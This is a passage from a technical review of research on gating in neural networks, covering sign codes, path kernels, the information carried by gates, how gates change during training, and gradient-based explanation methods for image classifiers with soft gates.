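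A rough calculation suggests how much the spreading matters. Negating 20% of a layer's outputs turns its output vector by about 53°, because the cosine of the angle is about 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the original magnitudes have the same distribution as the noise, replacing the magnitudes of all the active units gives a cosine of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, and so an angle of about 50°. Within one layer, the two disturbances are therefore about the same size. Negating 20% of the outputs in the last layer alone might do little more harm than replacing its magnitudes, but the paper doesn't report this test.

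Negating a unit's output has a further problem in ReLU networks, because it never turns the unit on or off and so doesn't test what happens when gates switch. If the unit is off, its output is zero and negation changes nothing. If it is on, negation produces a negative number, which the next layer never receives in normal operation. For example, a unit that outputs 3 and has a next weight of 2 contributes 6. Turning the unit off would reduce this to 0, but negating its output gives −6.

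It is also unclear whether the noise changes ReLU units that are off. The appendices give these units a sign of −1 and a magnitude of 0, but don't specify whether the experiment replaces that 0. If it does, each of these units outputs a negative number, about −0.8 on average, which could cause part of the 36-point loss. If the units stay at zero, the loss comes entirely from the units that are on.

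The noise also removes the typical size of each unit's output. A unit that usually outputs 5 and one that usually outputs 0.1 both get values drawn from the same distribution. A unit's typical size doesn't depend on the input, so some of the loss may not come from removing information about the particular image.

Göring and colleagues explain the differences between activation functions by how asymmetric they are. They consider the even part of each function $\varphi$, $[\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)]/2$, which is the same for $z$ and $-z$. At $z=1$ it is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh, the same order as the accuracy losses. The sizes fit less well, since SiLU's value is less than half of ReLU's but SiLU loses almost as much accuracy.

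They attribute the ResNets' resilience to skip connections, which they argue preserve the sign structure. Pooling might also explain it. Unlike a plain network, ResNet-18 averages each channel over a 4 × 4 grid of positions before the output layer. If each position gets its own noise, much of the noise averages out. In a ReLU network whose off units stay at zero, the average then roughly tracks the number of positions where the channel is on. The output layer would therefore receive a noisy count from 0 to 16 for each channel, which is much more information than one bit.

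### Pushing same-class codes apart

Göring and colleagues also asked whether a network needs similar codes for images of the same class to generalize. They measured purity, the share of an image's five nearest training images, by sign code, that have the same label as the image. Across plain networks of many sizes trained on SVHN, purity and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83.

To test for causation, they trained networks with a penalty on similar codes within a class. For each input, they computed soft gates $g = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z/0.005)$ from the pre-activations $z$ of all hidden layers and scaled this vector to length 1. They then added a multiple of

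$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P} (g_i\cdot g_j)^2$$

to the training loss, where $\mathcal P$ contains all pairs of different images with the same label in a batch. Gates are never negative, so a pair's term is close to zero only when the two images have almost no active units in common.

With this penalty, a SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was about 40%, compared with about 83% under normal training. Its purity fell to 0.34. ReLU and GELU networks also reached at least 97% training accuracy but lost much of their test accuracy.

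Penalizing similar signs instead of shared active units worked less well for these networks. It either made training unstable or left enough overlap for some generalization. The sign codes of two images can agree in exactly half of their positions, no more than random codes would, while a quarter of all units (256 in a layer of 1,024) are active for both images. For tanh networks, where negative outputs matter as much as positive ones, Göring and colleagues penalized similar signs, and test accuracy suffered less.

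This experiment is better evidence that shared gates matter than the flips are, because the network produces all the gates and values itself. The result is also consistent with the neural path kernel, which is zero for two images that share no active path.

But the penalty removes similarity between the full hidden outputs as well as the gates. When two images share no active ReLU units in a layer, the inner product of that layer's outputs is zero whatever their magnitudes. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may change correlated properties. Pushing apart randomly chosen pairs of images with the same strength would be a useful control, because it would separate the loss of class structure from the general effects of a strong penalty.

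### A sign-only score and its residual

The paper also derives a condition under which the signs alone determine the prediction. Let $S_j$ and $M_j$ be the sign and magnitude of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer, and $w_{cj}$ its weight in the score, or logit, for class $c$. Let $\mu_j(s)$ be the unit's average magnitude over inputs that give it the sign $s$. Then

$$f_c(x) = \underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj} S_j\, \mu_j(S_j) + b_c}_{\text{sign-only score}} + \underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj} S_j \big(M_j - \mu_j(S_j)\big)}_{\text{residual}} .$$

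This identity is exact. The sign-only score uses the best squared-error estimate of each unit's magnitude given only that unit's sign. For ReLU, $\mu_j(-1)$ is zero, so the score assigns each active unit its own average output when active and ignores the other units.

For example, suppose three ReLU units have average outputs of 2, 1 and 4 when they are on. Their weights in the "cat" score minus the "dog" score are 1, 1 and −1, and there are no biases.

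| Unit outputs | Full difference | Sign-only difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.2, 0 | 2.7 | 3 | −0.3 |
| 3, 2, 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |

The full network predicts "cat" for both images, but the sign-only version predicts "dog" for the second. The two versions can disagree only if the residual is at least as large as the sign-only difference and has the opposite sign.

The bound on disagreement follows from this. For an input $x$, let $\tilde M_c$ be the sign-only difference between the network's predicted class and a rival class $c$. Let $r_c$ be the root mean square of the matching residual, over all inputs with the same sign code and the same prediction. By Markov's inequality, the residual is at least as large as $|\tilde M_c|$ with probability at most $r_c^2/\tilde M_c^2$. Adding this up over the $C-1$ rival classes gives

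$$\Pr(\text{disagreement}) \le (C-1)\;\mathbb E\big[Z(x)^{-2}\big], \qquad Z(x) = \min_c \frac{|\tilde M_c|}{r_c} .$$

With ten classes, the bound is 36% if $Z$ is 5 for every input and 9% if it is 10. Göring and colleagues report median values of $Z$ between about 4 and 10 for plain SiLU networks with six or twelve layers on CIFAR-10. The measured disagreement was below 10% in their wide, deep networks. This is better evidence for the importance of signs than the noise experiment, because it compares the predictions image by image and each unit keeps its typical magnitude.

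They argue that $Z$ grows with the square root of the width. If the units favour the predicted class on average, the sign-only difference grows in proportion to their number, while uncorrelated residuals partly cancel. Going from 64 to 4,096 units should therefore multiply $Z$ by eight, but in their six-layer SiLU networks it rose only from about 4 to about 9. One likely reason is that, as they report, residuals can be strongly correlated in layers of 512 or more units. They attribute this to most units in such layers being effectively always on or always off. The signs of those units carry almost no information about the input.

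Estimating $r_c$ is also difficult because it requires several inputs with exactly the same sign code. The paper uses a substitute that treats the units' residuals as uncorrelated, so the reported values of $Z$ only approximate the quantity in the theorem.

The theorem explains least about the networks that best tolerated random magnitudes. For plain tanh networks, $Z$ is about 0.5, and a value of 0.5 for every input would give a useless bound of 3,600%. $Z$ is also small for ResNets because their skip connections make the residuals larger. Göring and colleagues acknowledge both cases and rely on the interventions for these networks.

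### Measuring the information in the gates

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* measures, in bits, the mutual information between the gates and the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For ten equally common digits, the label has about 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so the gates can carry at most that much information about it.

Let $Y$ be the label, $T$ the outputs of one layer, and $\Pi$ the gating pattern of that layer and all earlier ones. The information that $\Pi$ and $T$ carry together is the information in $\Pi$ plus what $T$ adds, or the information in $T$ plus what $\Pi$ adds. Setting these two sums equal gives

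$$I(Y;T) = \underbrace{I(Y;\Pi)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{I(Y;T\mid\Pi)}_{\text{within-region}} - \underbrace{I(Y;\Pi\mid T)}_{\text{routing loss}} .$$

The routing information is the information about the label contained in the gating pattern. The within-region information is the additional information about the label that the outputs provide once the pattern is known. The routing loss is the information about the label that is in the pattern but no longer in the outputs.

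A small network illustrates all three. The input $x$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. The first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a second-layer unit adds them, so $T$ is the absolute value of $x$. The gates reveal only the sign of $x$.

| Label | Routing | Within-region | Routing loss | Information in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether $x$ is positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
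| Whether $x$ is 3 or −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either the gates or the outputs can therefore carry more information about the label.

The paper measured the routing information in narrow networks with three hidden layers of five or seven units, trained on MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. The routing information rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to 2.0 bits in the third, while a separate estimate of the information in the layers' outputs stayed near 2.7 bits. The gap between the two therefore narrowed from about 1.8 to 0.65 bits. The paper notes that its estimator for the outputs tends to overestimate for layers with few units, so the true gap may be smaller.

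The pattern at the third layer includes the gates of the first two, so it carries at least as much information as they do. The increase with depth is therefore less informative than it seems, since only its size depends on the network. The remaining gap agrees with the sign-code results, in which the signs of narrow networks also fell short.

### When every input has its own pattern

We can estimate the routing information by counting how often each label occurs with each pattern. This works if most patterns occur several times. If each of 10,000 test images has its own pattern, every pattern occurs with exactly one label, and the estimate equals the full label entropy of 3.32 bits. The same would happen with randomly assigned labels, so we can't learn anything about the network from this estimate.

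The MNIST networks reach this point at a modest width. With three hidden layers and ten input numbers, the ratio of distinct patterns to test images was as follows:

| Units per layer | Patterns per image |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.998 |

Standard statistical corrections don't help. When there were more than 0.9 patterns per image, one correction subtracted so much that the average estimate was negative, and the other three left it within 0.07 bits of the maximum. The estimates also vary less between training runs as the bias grows, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that they are accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid the problem because they are tested on new images, where a unique pattern helps only if nearby patterns have the same label.

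*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* instead merges patterns whose collapsed maps are nearly the same. Two patterns can merge if the same units are on in the last layer considered and their matrices $A$ and $A'$ satisfy

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|A\|+\|A'\|\big)} \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Merging patterns discards information, so the true routing information of the merged patterns can't exceed that of the original ones. It also leaves more images per pattern, which makes the counts more reliable.

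Merging helps only if the network has many nearly equal maps. With ten or more input numbers and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it brought the estimate 0.27 to 0.43 bits below the maximum for networks with 15 units per layer. The reduction was at most 0.07 bits with 25 units and 0.004 bits with 50. If the last layer alone gives every image a different pattern, this rule can't merge any of them. Changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the estimate by up to 0.3 bits.

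Even a reliable estimate doesn't show that the network has learned the classes. The paper tested this on points in a plane, each belonging to one of seven classes. It trained some networks on the correct labels and others on shuffled labels, then measured how much information the gates carried about the correct labels, which have an entropy of 2.64 bits. All the networks had three hidden layers, and the merged estimates use $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

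| Units per layer | Training labels | Test accuracy (%) | Routing information (bits) | After merging (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 97.9 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| 5 | Shuffled | 19.6 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 25 | Correct | 99.5 | 2.54 | 2.36 |
| 25 | Shuffled | 15.9 | 2.43 | 2.33 |

The wide network trained on shuffled labels predicts only 15.9% of the correct labels, but its gates carry almost as much information about them as those of the properly trained network. Its gates divide the plane into small regions, and points in the same region usually belong to the same class. Merging removes almost none of this effect. Unique patterns aren't the main source of the information, because the network has only about one pattern for every four points. The paper doesn't include the same test on MNIST, so it's unclear how much of the 2.0 bits there comes from learning.

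## How gates are learned

Gates copied late in training produce better networks than gates copied early, so training must improve the gates. But a hard gate has zero slope except where it switches, so the gradient of the loss has no term for the effect of opening or closing a gate. Gradient descent therefore can't select gates by their effect on the loss.

### How gates move without a gradient

In a ReLU network, gates change because they share weights with the values. Suppose a network's output is a single ReLU unit with weights (1, −0.5) and no bias. For the input P = (1, 1), its pre-activation is 0.5, so it is on. For Q = (0, 1), its pre-activation is −0.5, so it is off. If the target for P is 2, one gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5, adds 0.75 to each weight and makes them (1.75, 0.25). The output for P is now 2, but the pre-activation for Q has also risen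 to 0.25, so the unit is now on for Q.

The step depended only on the error at P, because the unit was off for Q and a unit gets no gradient from inputs for which it is off. Turning on for Q may raise or lower the error there, but this can affect the gradient only in later steps, when the gate is already open.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe training as a sequence of switching times. Between two switches, the path features of all the training inputs stay fixed and only the path values change. In their split of the neural tangent kernel, $K = \phi(x)^\top V \phi(x')$, the matrix $V$ changes continuously while the features $\phi$ jump at each switch. The periods between switches can be very short, because a switch in any gate ends a period. With 512 hidden units and 60,000 training images, the MNIST experiment has about 31 million gates, one per hidden unit per image.

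Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a network small enough to follow every switch. It has three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1. The label is positive for the outer two and negative for 0, so no single threshold separates the classes. The network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx+b) + g,$$

and gradient descent trains $w$, $b$ and $g$ with the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes. As long as $|w| > |b|$, each outer input turns on one unit. The input 0 turns on both units if $b$ is positive and neither if it isn't.

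While both units are off for the input 0, only the outer inputs affect $b$, and they raise it. Once $b$ is positive, the input 0 also contributes, and late in training it lowers $b$ about three times as strongly as the outer inputs raise it. So $b$ falls about twice as fast as it rose, and the units are on for the input 0 in about a third of the steps. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $b$ tends to zero if $|w|$ stays above $|b|$. The steps keep shrinking, but the gates for the input 0 never stop switching.

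Training can also get stuck. If $b$ falls to $-|w|$ or below, both units are off for all three inputs and neither $w$ nor $b$ has a gradient. The network can then learn only the constant $g$, and its loss cannot fall below $\log(27/4)$, or about 1.91. If training starts with $|w| > |b|$, a constant step size below half the starting $|w|$ prevents this. These guarantees rely on the two units sharing $w$ and $b$. When Nguyen and colleagues give the units separate input weights, they can guarantee success only from a narrower set of starting points.

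### The gradient through a sigmoid gate

Deep gated networks that learn their gates use sigmoids, which do have a slope. The derivative of the path sum with respect to a weight $\theta$ then has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta} = \Big\langle \frac{\partial \phi(x)}{\partial\theta},\, v \Big\rangle + \Big\langle \phi(x),\, \frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta} \Big\rangle .$$

With hard gates, the first term is zero between switches. To see what it does with sigmoid gates, take one unit with gate weights $u$, value weights $w$ and output $G(u \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is

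$$G'(q)\,(w \cdot x)\,x, \qquad q = u \cdot x, \qquad G'(q) = \beta\, G(q)\,\big(1 - G(q)\big).$$

If the output is too low and $w \cdot x$ is positive, gradient descent opens the gate further. The gate's update now depends on how opening it would affect the output. With $\beta = 4$, the slope $G'$ is 1 at a pre-activation of 0, 0.42 at 0.5 and about 0.001 at 2, so training barely changes gates that are far from their threshold.

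The gate network and the value network have separate weights, so the tangent kernel of the whole system is the sum of a gate part and a value part. Lakshminarayanan and Singh computed both parts for 100 MNIST images, ten of each digit, and found them similar in size. They suggest that the two parts are perhaps equally important for generalization.

That claim goes further than the measurement, which shows only that training the gate network can change the outputs about as much as training the value network can. The size of a kernel doesn't measure whether those changes help on new images. The size of the kernel's gate part also depends on $\beta$. For a gate at its threshold, doubling $\beta$ doubles the slope and quadruples the gate's contribution to the kernel. The result doesn't carry over to an ordinary ReLU network, because the gate part there is zero.

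### How the path kernel comes to fit the labels

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also measured how the neural path kernel changes during training. They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 units to distinguish the digits 4 and 7, with the labels −1 and +1. For 100 images of each digit, they computed the kernel's Gram matrix, divided it by the sum of its diagonal entries to get $\hat H$, and tracked

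$$\nu = y^\top \hat H^{-1} y = \sum_i \frac{(u_i \cdot y)^2}{\rho_i},$$

where $y$ is the vector of labels and $u_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\hat H$. The measure is low when the labels lie mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the combinations of outputs that a kernel method learns fastest. A similar quantity appears in a known bound on the error of very wide networks.

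Suppose, for example, that there are four images, two of each digit, and that each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, $a$ with the other image of the same digit and $b$ with each image of the other digit. Then the measure is $\nu = 16/(1 + a - 2b)$. If the kernel doesn't distinguish the digits, with $a = b = 0.5$, $\nu$ is 32. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, it is about 11.

In the experiment, $\nu$ fell during training. The path kernel is the inner product of the images times the number of paths they share, and training doesn't change the images, so the fall must come from the shared paths. This is direct evidence that an ordinary ReLU network's gates adapt to its labels. The implications for generalization are less clear, because a network that memorizes shuffled labels might also align its path kernel with them, and the experiment covers only one pair of digits.

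### When gates settle

Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, propose that the gates settle in a first stage of training, and that the weights keep improving in a second stage while the gates stay nearly fixed. They prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves an input's gating pattern unchanged, because almost every pre-activation is nonzero and a small enough change can't reverse its sign. But the theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be, so it can't show that gates settle in practice.

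To compare how early gates and weights settle during training, researchers trained 18 combinations of model and dataset, from small fully connected networks to transformers. After every batch, they recorded the average size of the weight changes and the share of gates that had changed state on a fixed set of validation inputs. They scaled each curve to run from about 0 to 1 and took its average, which is low if the curve drops early. The average was lower for the gates than for the weights in 17 of the 18 combinations. The ratio of the wethe weights' average to the gates' average was 3.85 on average. The exception was a fully connected network on MNIST, with a ratio of 0.71.

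Part of this difference may come from the optimizer. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale their steps, so with a constant learning rate the weight changes can stay large even when the gradient is small. Twelve of the 18 runs used Adam or AdamW, and the four highest ratios, from 7.2 to 12, all come from transformers trained with AdamW. The six runs with stochastic gradient descent have an average ratio of about 1.8. In the transformers, the measurement also covers only the gates in the feed-forward blocks, the parts that use ReLU.

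Gates can keep improving even when the switching rate is low, because small changes add up over thousands of steps. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment with six stages of training, the switches after the tenth pass through the data still added about seven points of accuracy.

Training can become much simpler once the gates stop changing. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) considers the case where each training example turns on at most one unit. With the gates fixed, each unit learns exactly as a linear model would on the examples that turn it on. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the gates' final state. It groups units whose weights and biases have aligned and proves that no two groups have the same gating pattern over the training inputs.

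### The gates that learn fastest

These results do not show which gates a network learns. *Make Haste Slowly* proposes that a ReLU network behaves like a linear network with fixed gates, and that it ends up with the gates that let it learn fastest. In the exclusive-or task described earlier, the possible gating patterns are one pathway per class or one pathway per example.

Each pathway is a linear network that learns from only the examples that turn it on. Under the theory's assumptions, the strength $a$ of its learned connection from input to output follows

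$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a\,d).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale, $s$ measures how strongly the pathway's inputs correlate with their labels, and $d$ is the variance of the inputs in the relevant direction. If $a$ starts close to zero, it grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

The two positive examples are $(1, -1, \Delta)$ and $(-1, 1, \Delta)$. In a pathway for the whole class, their first two coordinates cancel and only the third correlates with the label, which gives $s = \Delta/2$. A pathway for one example can use all three coordinates, but it learns from only one of the four examples, so

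$$s = \tfrac14\sqrt{2+\Delta^2} = \sqrt{\tfrac18 + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{16}} .$$

| $\Delta$ | $s$, one pathway per class | $s$, one pathway per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Setting the two equal gives $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, the threshold of about 0.82. Exponential growth magnifies modest differences in $s$. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the per-example pathways grow 1.5 times as fast as the per-class pathways, so they grow a thousandfold in the time the per-class pathways grow a hundredfold.

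In the paper's simulations, ReLU networks took about as long as the faster gated network to bring the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, across the range of $\Delta$.

Tiny starting weights, typically about 0.00002 in these simulations, probably let a ReLU network learn its gates without trying both designs and picking one. A weight vector this short can turn to any direction, switching its gates as it turns, while still too small to affect the output. Units that happen to point in useful directions then grow first. With larger starting weights, units would need to change much more to switch their gates, and the match might fail.

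The theory also requires that training minimize the squared error in small steps and that each pathway have enough units to learn its part of the task. The input-label correlation matrix must share its main directions with the input correlation matrix, and the weights must align with these directions early in training. The paper treats this alignment as equivalent to assuming that the network successfully learns features.

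### Units that serve several contexts

In the paper's task with objects in three contexts, some units of the ReLU network were always on. The rest were each on in two contexts, like the pathways of the matching gated network, so no unit specialized in a single context.

The theory attributes this to learning speed. A pathway that is on in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as one that is on in a single context, so it learns faster on this task. When all six possible context pathways were trained together, the single-context ones stayed inactive. With four contexts, the pathways that matched the ReLU network were each on in three, and with five contexts, each was on in four. But more sharing doesn't always make learning faster. In the exclusive-or task, two examples that share a pathway lose the coordinates on which they disagree, so the per-example pathways learn faster when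 $\Delta$ is small.

The paper also aims to prove that no other set of gates could reproduce the ReLU network's learning. It first shows that, with two objects and two contexts, no hidden unit can be on for exactly the pairs (object 1, context 2) and (object 2, context 1). The unit's pre-activations for these two pairs would have to add up to a positive number, and those for the other two pairs to zero or less, but both sums contain the same four weights. The paper concludes that a unit's gate must depend on the context alone, unless the unit is on for only one example.

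That conclusion misses a case. A unit with weights −1 and 2 for the two objects and −1 and 2 for the two contexts is off for object 1 in context 1 and on for the other three pairs, so its gate depends on both the object and the context. The proof therefore doesn't establish uniqueness, although this doesn't affect the close match between the simulated networks.

The paper also tested the predicted gates more directly. It recorded the gates of the ReLU network's hidden units at intervals during several training runs, then clustered the units by which examples turned them on. Four clusters gave exactly the predicted set: one group that is always on and three that are each on in two contexts. This is stronger evidence than the loss curves, because different gates could in principle produce the same curves. However, the method requires choosing the number of clusters and assumes that each unit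 type keeps the same gates throughout training.

A second hidden layer lets a network gate on combinations of object and context, but the network still used pathways that were each on in two contexts. Its first hidden layer was on for every input, so it acted as a linear layer and the second layer did all the gating. The always-on pathway aligned at around pass 500, and the context pathways only at around pass 12,000. Over 100 runs, the loss dropped at varying times in both the ReLU networks and the matching gated networks, and the theory still predicted the order of the stages but no longer the exact curve.

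The result is a reason not to judge units one at a time when interpreting a network. A unit that is on in several contexts can look disorganized even though it belongs to a simple group that learns a specific part of the task. However, according to the paper, the approach is useful only if a few pathways suffice.

### More paths for easier regions

Lorik and colleagues reach a related idea by counting paths. In their circle task, the target varies slowly along the top half of the circle and rapidly along the bottom half. They trained a ReLU network and a deep linearly gated network, each with five hidden layers of 16 units. The gates in the linearly gated network are half-spaces of the input. At several points in training, they counted the active paths that pairs of inputs share.

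By the third pass through the data, when the loss had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.25, both networks had many more active paths for the top half than for the bottom half. This pattern stayed broadly the same until the end of training. The networks also fitted the top half first, within a few passes, while the bottom half took more than 100.

A modest preference in each layer produces a large difference in active paths, because path counts multiply across layers. If 10 of the 16 units in every layer are on for an input in the top half and 6 are on for an input in the bottom half, the first input has about 13 times as many active paths. In the linearly gated network, drawing each unit's half-space shows the preference directly. In a sample of four units from the last hidden layer, three were on for roughly the top half of the circle.

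This differs from the familiar result that networks learn slowly varying functions first. That result assumes a fixed tangent kernel, whereas here the kernel changed substantially during training. Lorik and colleagues point out that gradient descent is not designed to improve the kernel, since each step only follows the current one. They suggest that the kernel changes because the regions where paths are active move.

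Training took more than ten times as long with frozen random gates, so moving the gates helps on this task. But this doesn't show that it helps because the gates favour the top half. The networks might fit the top half first for the familiar reason and gain paths there as a side effect. Fitting the top half and gaining paths there could also reinforce each other, because more active paths make the tangent kernel larger for those inputs, so the network's outputs on them change faster in response to errors.

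Lorik and colleagues conjecture that paths generally move to cover the regions where the target is simpler. To test this on images, they kept the labels of the first five Fashion-MNIST classes, from T-shirts to coats, and made the labels of the other five, from sandals to ankle boots, much more complicated. They split each of those other classes into five clusters of images and randomly assigned the remaining five labels to the 25 clusters. In networks with five hidden layers of 128 units, images from the simpler half had more active paths throughout training.

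This fits the conjecture, but the path counts of the two halves might differ because coats and sandals look different rather than because of their labels. Scrambling the labels of the first five classes instead would separate these explanations. If the conjecture is right, the sandals and boots should then have more paths.

Lorik and colleagues call the learned gates very beneficial on the circle. On Fashion-MNIST, however, they treat the same preference for easy regions as a weakness of gradient descent, because the difficult region gets fewer paths when it presumably needs more. Both could be true if the preference speeds up early learning but slows down later learning. They propose looking for an optimizer that moves paths towards the difficult region, which would also test this explanation.

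## Gates and values in transformer layers and in explanation methods

Most of the evidence so far comes from ReLU networks, but current language models and many image models use smooth activation functions. These models can still be split into gates and values, although the gates are no longer simply on or off.

### Soft gates

SiLU (also called Swish) and GELU both multiply the pre-activation $q$ by a number between 0 and 1:

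$$\mathrm{SiLU}(q) = q\,\sigma(q), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(q) = q\,\Phi(q).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid that deep gated networks use, with $\beta = 1$, and $\Phi(q)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $q$. Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, put these functions on one scale with the gate $\sigma(\tau q)$. The gate times $q$ is exactly SiLU when $\tau = 1$, approximates GELU with an error below 0.3% when $\tau = 1.702$, and approaches ReLU as $\tau$ grows without limit. Tanh doesn't fit this pattern because its gate blends the constants 1 and −1, so the pre-activation sets the gate but doesn't pass through it.

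In an appendix, Satkiewicz and colleagues also write out the path sum for any activation function of the form gate times pre-activation. The only difference from the ReLU case is that a path's activity can be any number between 0 and 1. If a path's three SiLU units have pre-activations of 2, 1 and −1, their gates are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, and the path's activity is their product, 0.17, compared with 0 in a ReLU network.

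With soft gates, no path is completely inactive, so we can't count shared active paths. We can still take the inner product of two inputs' path features, which weights each path by its activity for both inputs. The collapsed map is also no longer constant within regions, because almost any change in the input changes the gates a little. Soft gates also depend on the size of the weights. Tripling a SiLU unit's weights, for example, can raise its pre-activation from 1 to 3 and its gate from 0.73 to 0.95. The sign codes of SiLU and GELU networks record only whether each gate is above or below one half.

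### Fixed gates and gradients give different answers

With soft gates, the collapsed map's matrix no longer equals the gradient, which also includes the effect of the input on the gates. For a SiLU unit with one input $x$, a weight of 1 and no bias, the slope with the gate held fixed is $\sigma(x)$, while the gradient is

$$\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

| Input | Output | Slope with the gate fixed | Gradient |
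|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

For the input −2, the fixed-gate slope and the gradient have opposite signs. The fixed-gate slope is the right one for splitting up the output, because multiplying it by the input gives the output, −0.24, while the gradient times the input is 0.18. But predicting how the output responds to a small change requires the gradient. The fixed-gate slope predicts that the output rises if the input rises to −1.9, when in fact it falls slightly, to −0.25, because the gate opens a little and lets through more of a negative number.

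Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, extend this to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where the matrix or gate $L(X)$ depends on the input. The derivative then has two parts:

$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)\big)X .$$

To explain a prediction, DAVE keeps only $L(X)$, because the other term can amplify tiny changes in the image. Even with the gates held fixed, the resulting maps show grid-like patterns from the patches, so DAVE also averages the maps over small shifts, rotations and random noise.

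### Explaining image classifiers with softened gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues call the fixed-gate weights of a class score its pullback, because they carry the score's direction back to the pixels. In a ReLU network the pullback is the gradient, and they change it by softening the gates only in the backward pass, so the predictions stay the same. A ReLU with pre-activation $q$ gets a gate of $\Phi(q/0.6)$, which is 0.31 instead of 0 at $q = -0.3$, and 0.69 instead of 1 at $q = 0.3$. In the backward pass, max pooling also sends some of the signal to positions that didn't have the largest value.

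The softened gate approximates the average gate over similar images if pre-activations are normally distributed around their current values. Extending this approximation to a whole network requires the pre-activations to vary independently. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider independence less plausible in attention layers, so they hold those gates fixed without softening them.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional ReLU networks, ResNet50 and VGG, and a Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). For each network, they replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures. One uses a single backward pass, and another changes the image in five steps to raise the class score. The other two average over noisy images, one of them with noise in the network's weights as well. With five measures of quality, this gives 60 comparisons:

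| What the measure tests | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: error in predicting score changes when patches change | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus: share of the explanation on the right images in a mosaic | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Max sensitivity: change in the explanation after a tiny image change | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation: whether highly rated patches affect the score more | 6 | 1 | 5 |
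| Monotonicity correlation: whether highly rated pixels make the score vary more | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 7 | 7 |

A result counts as better or worse only if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference excludes zero. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so results whose intervals barely exclude zero are uncertain. The large gains in infidelity and focus don't depend on this adjustment.

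The benefit of holding gates fixed is harder to judge. In the two convolutional networks, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons, but an unsoftened pullback in these networks equals the gradient, so all of the gain comes from softening. Only the PVT comparisons test fixed gates by themselves, and pullbacks did better in 13 of those 20. With a single backward pass, infidelity fell from 83.3 to 6.0 in ResNet50 but only from 8.9 to 6.3 in PVT, where monotonicity and stability also got slightly worse. The strongest results therefore come from softening the gates. A softened pullback also no longer splits up the network's actual output, because it includes signals that the network blocked.

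The five-step method did worse than gradients on a sixth measure, which Satkiewicz and colleagues treat as a sanity check and leave out of the 60 comparisons. It compares the explanation for the correct class with the explanation for a random class, which should differ. In ResNet50, the average correlation between the two was 0.21 with pullbacks and 0.002 with gradients, and it was also higher with pullbacks in the other networks. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features. That is plausible, since the method can add ostrich-like necks and beaks to photographs without ostriches. But part of the explanation might also be the same for every class.

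Satkiewicz and colleagues also use the path sum to explain why softening helps. Hard gates give every active path the same activity, even if its units are barely on. If one path goes through three units with pre-activations of 0.1 and another through three with pre-activations of 2, hard gates give both an activity of 1. Softened gates give them activities of about 0.18 and 1, so the strongly active path counts for more. They conclude that networks do much of their computation along strongly active paths and conjecture that most of these paths become fixed early in training.

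The experiments don't test this explanation directly. Softening also includes paths that were off. For example, a path whose three pre-activations are each −0.1 gets an activity of 0.08. Softening also makes the method's explanations change more smoothly between images. Either effect could produce some of the gains. A more direct test would be to remove weakly active paths from the network and measure the loss of accuracy.

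### Gated layers already separate the weights

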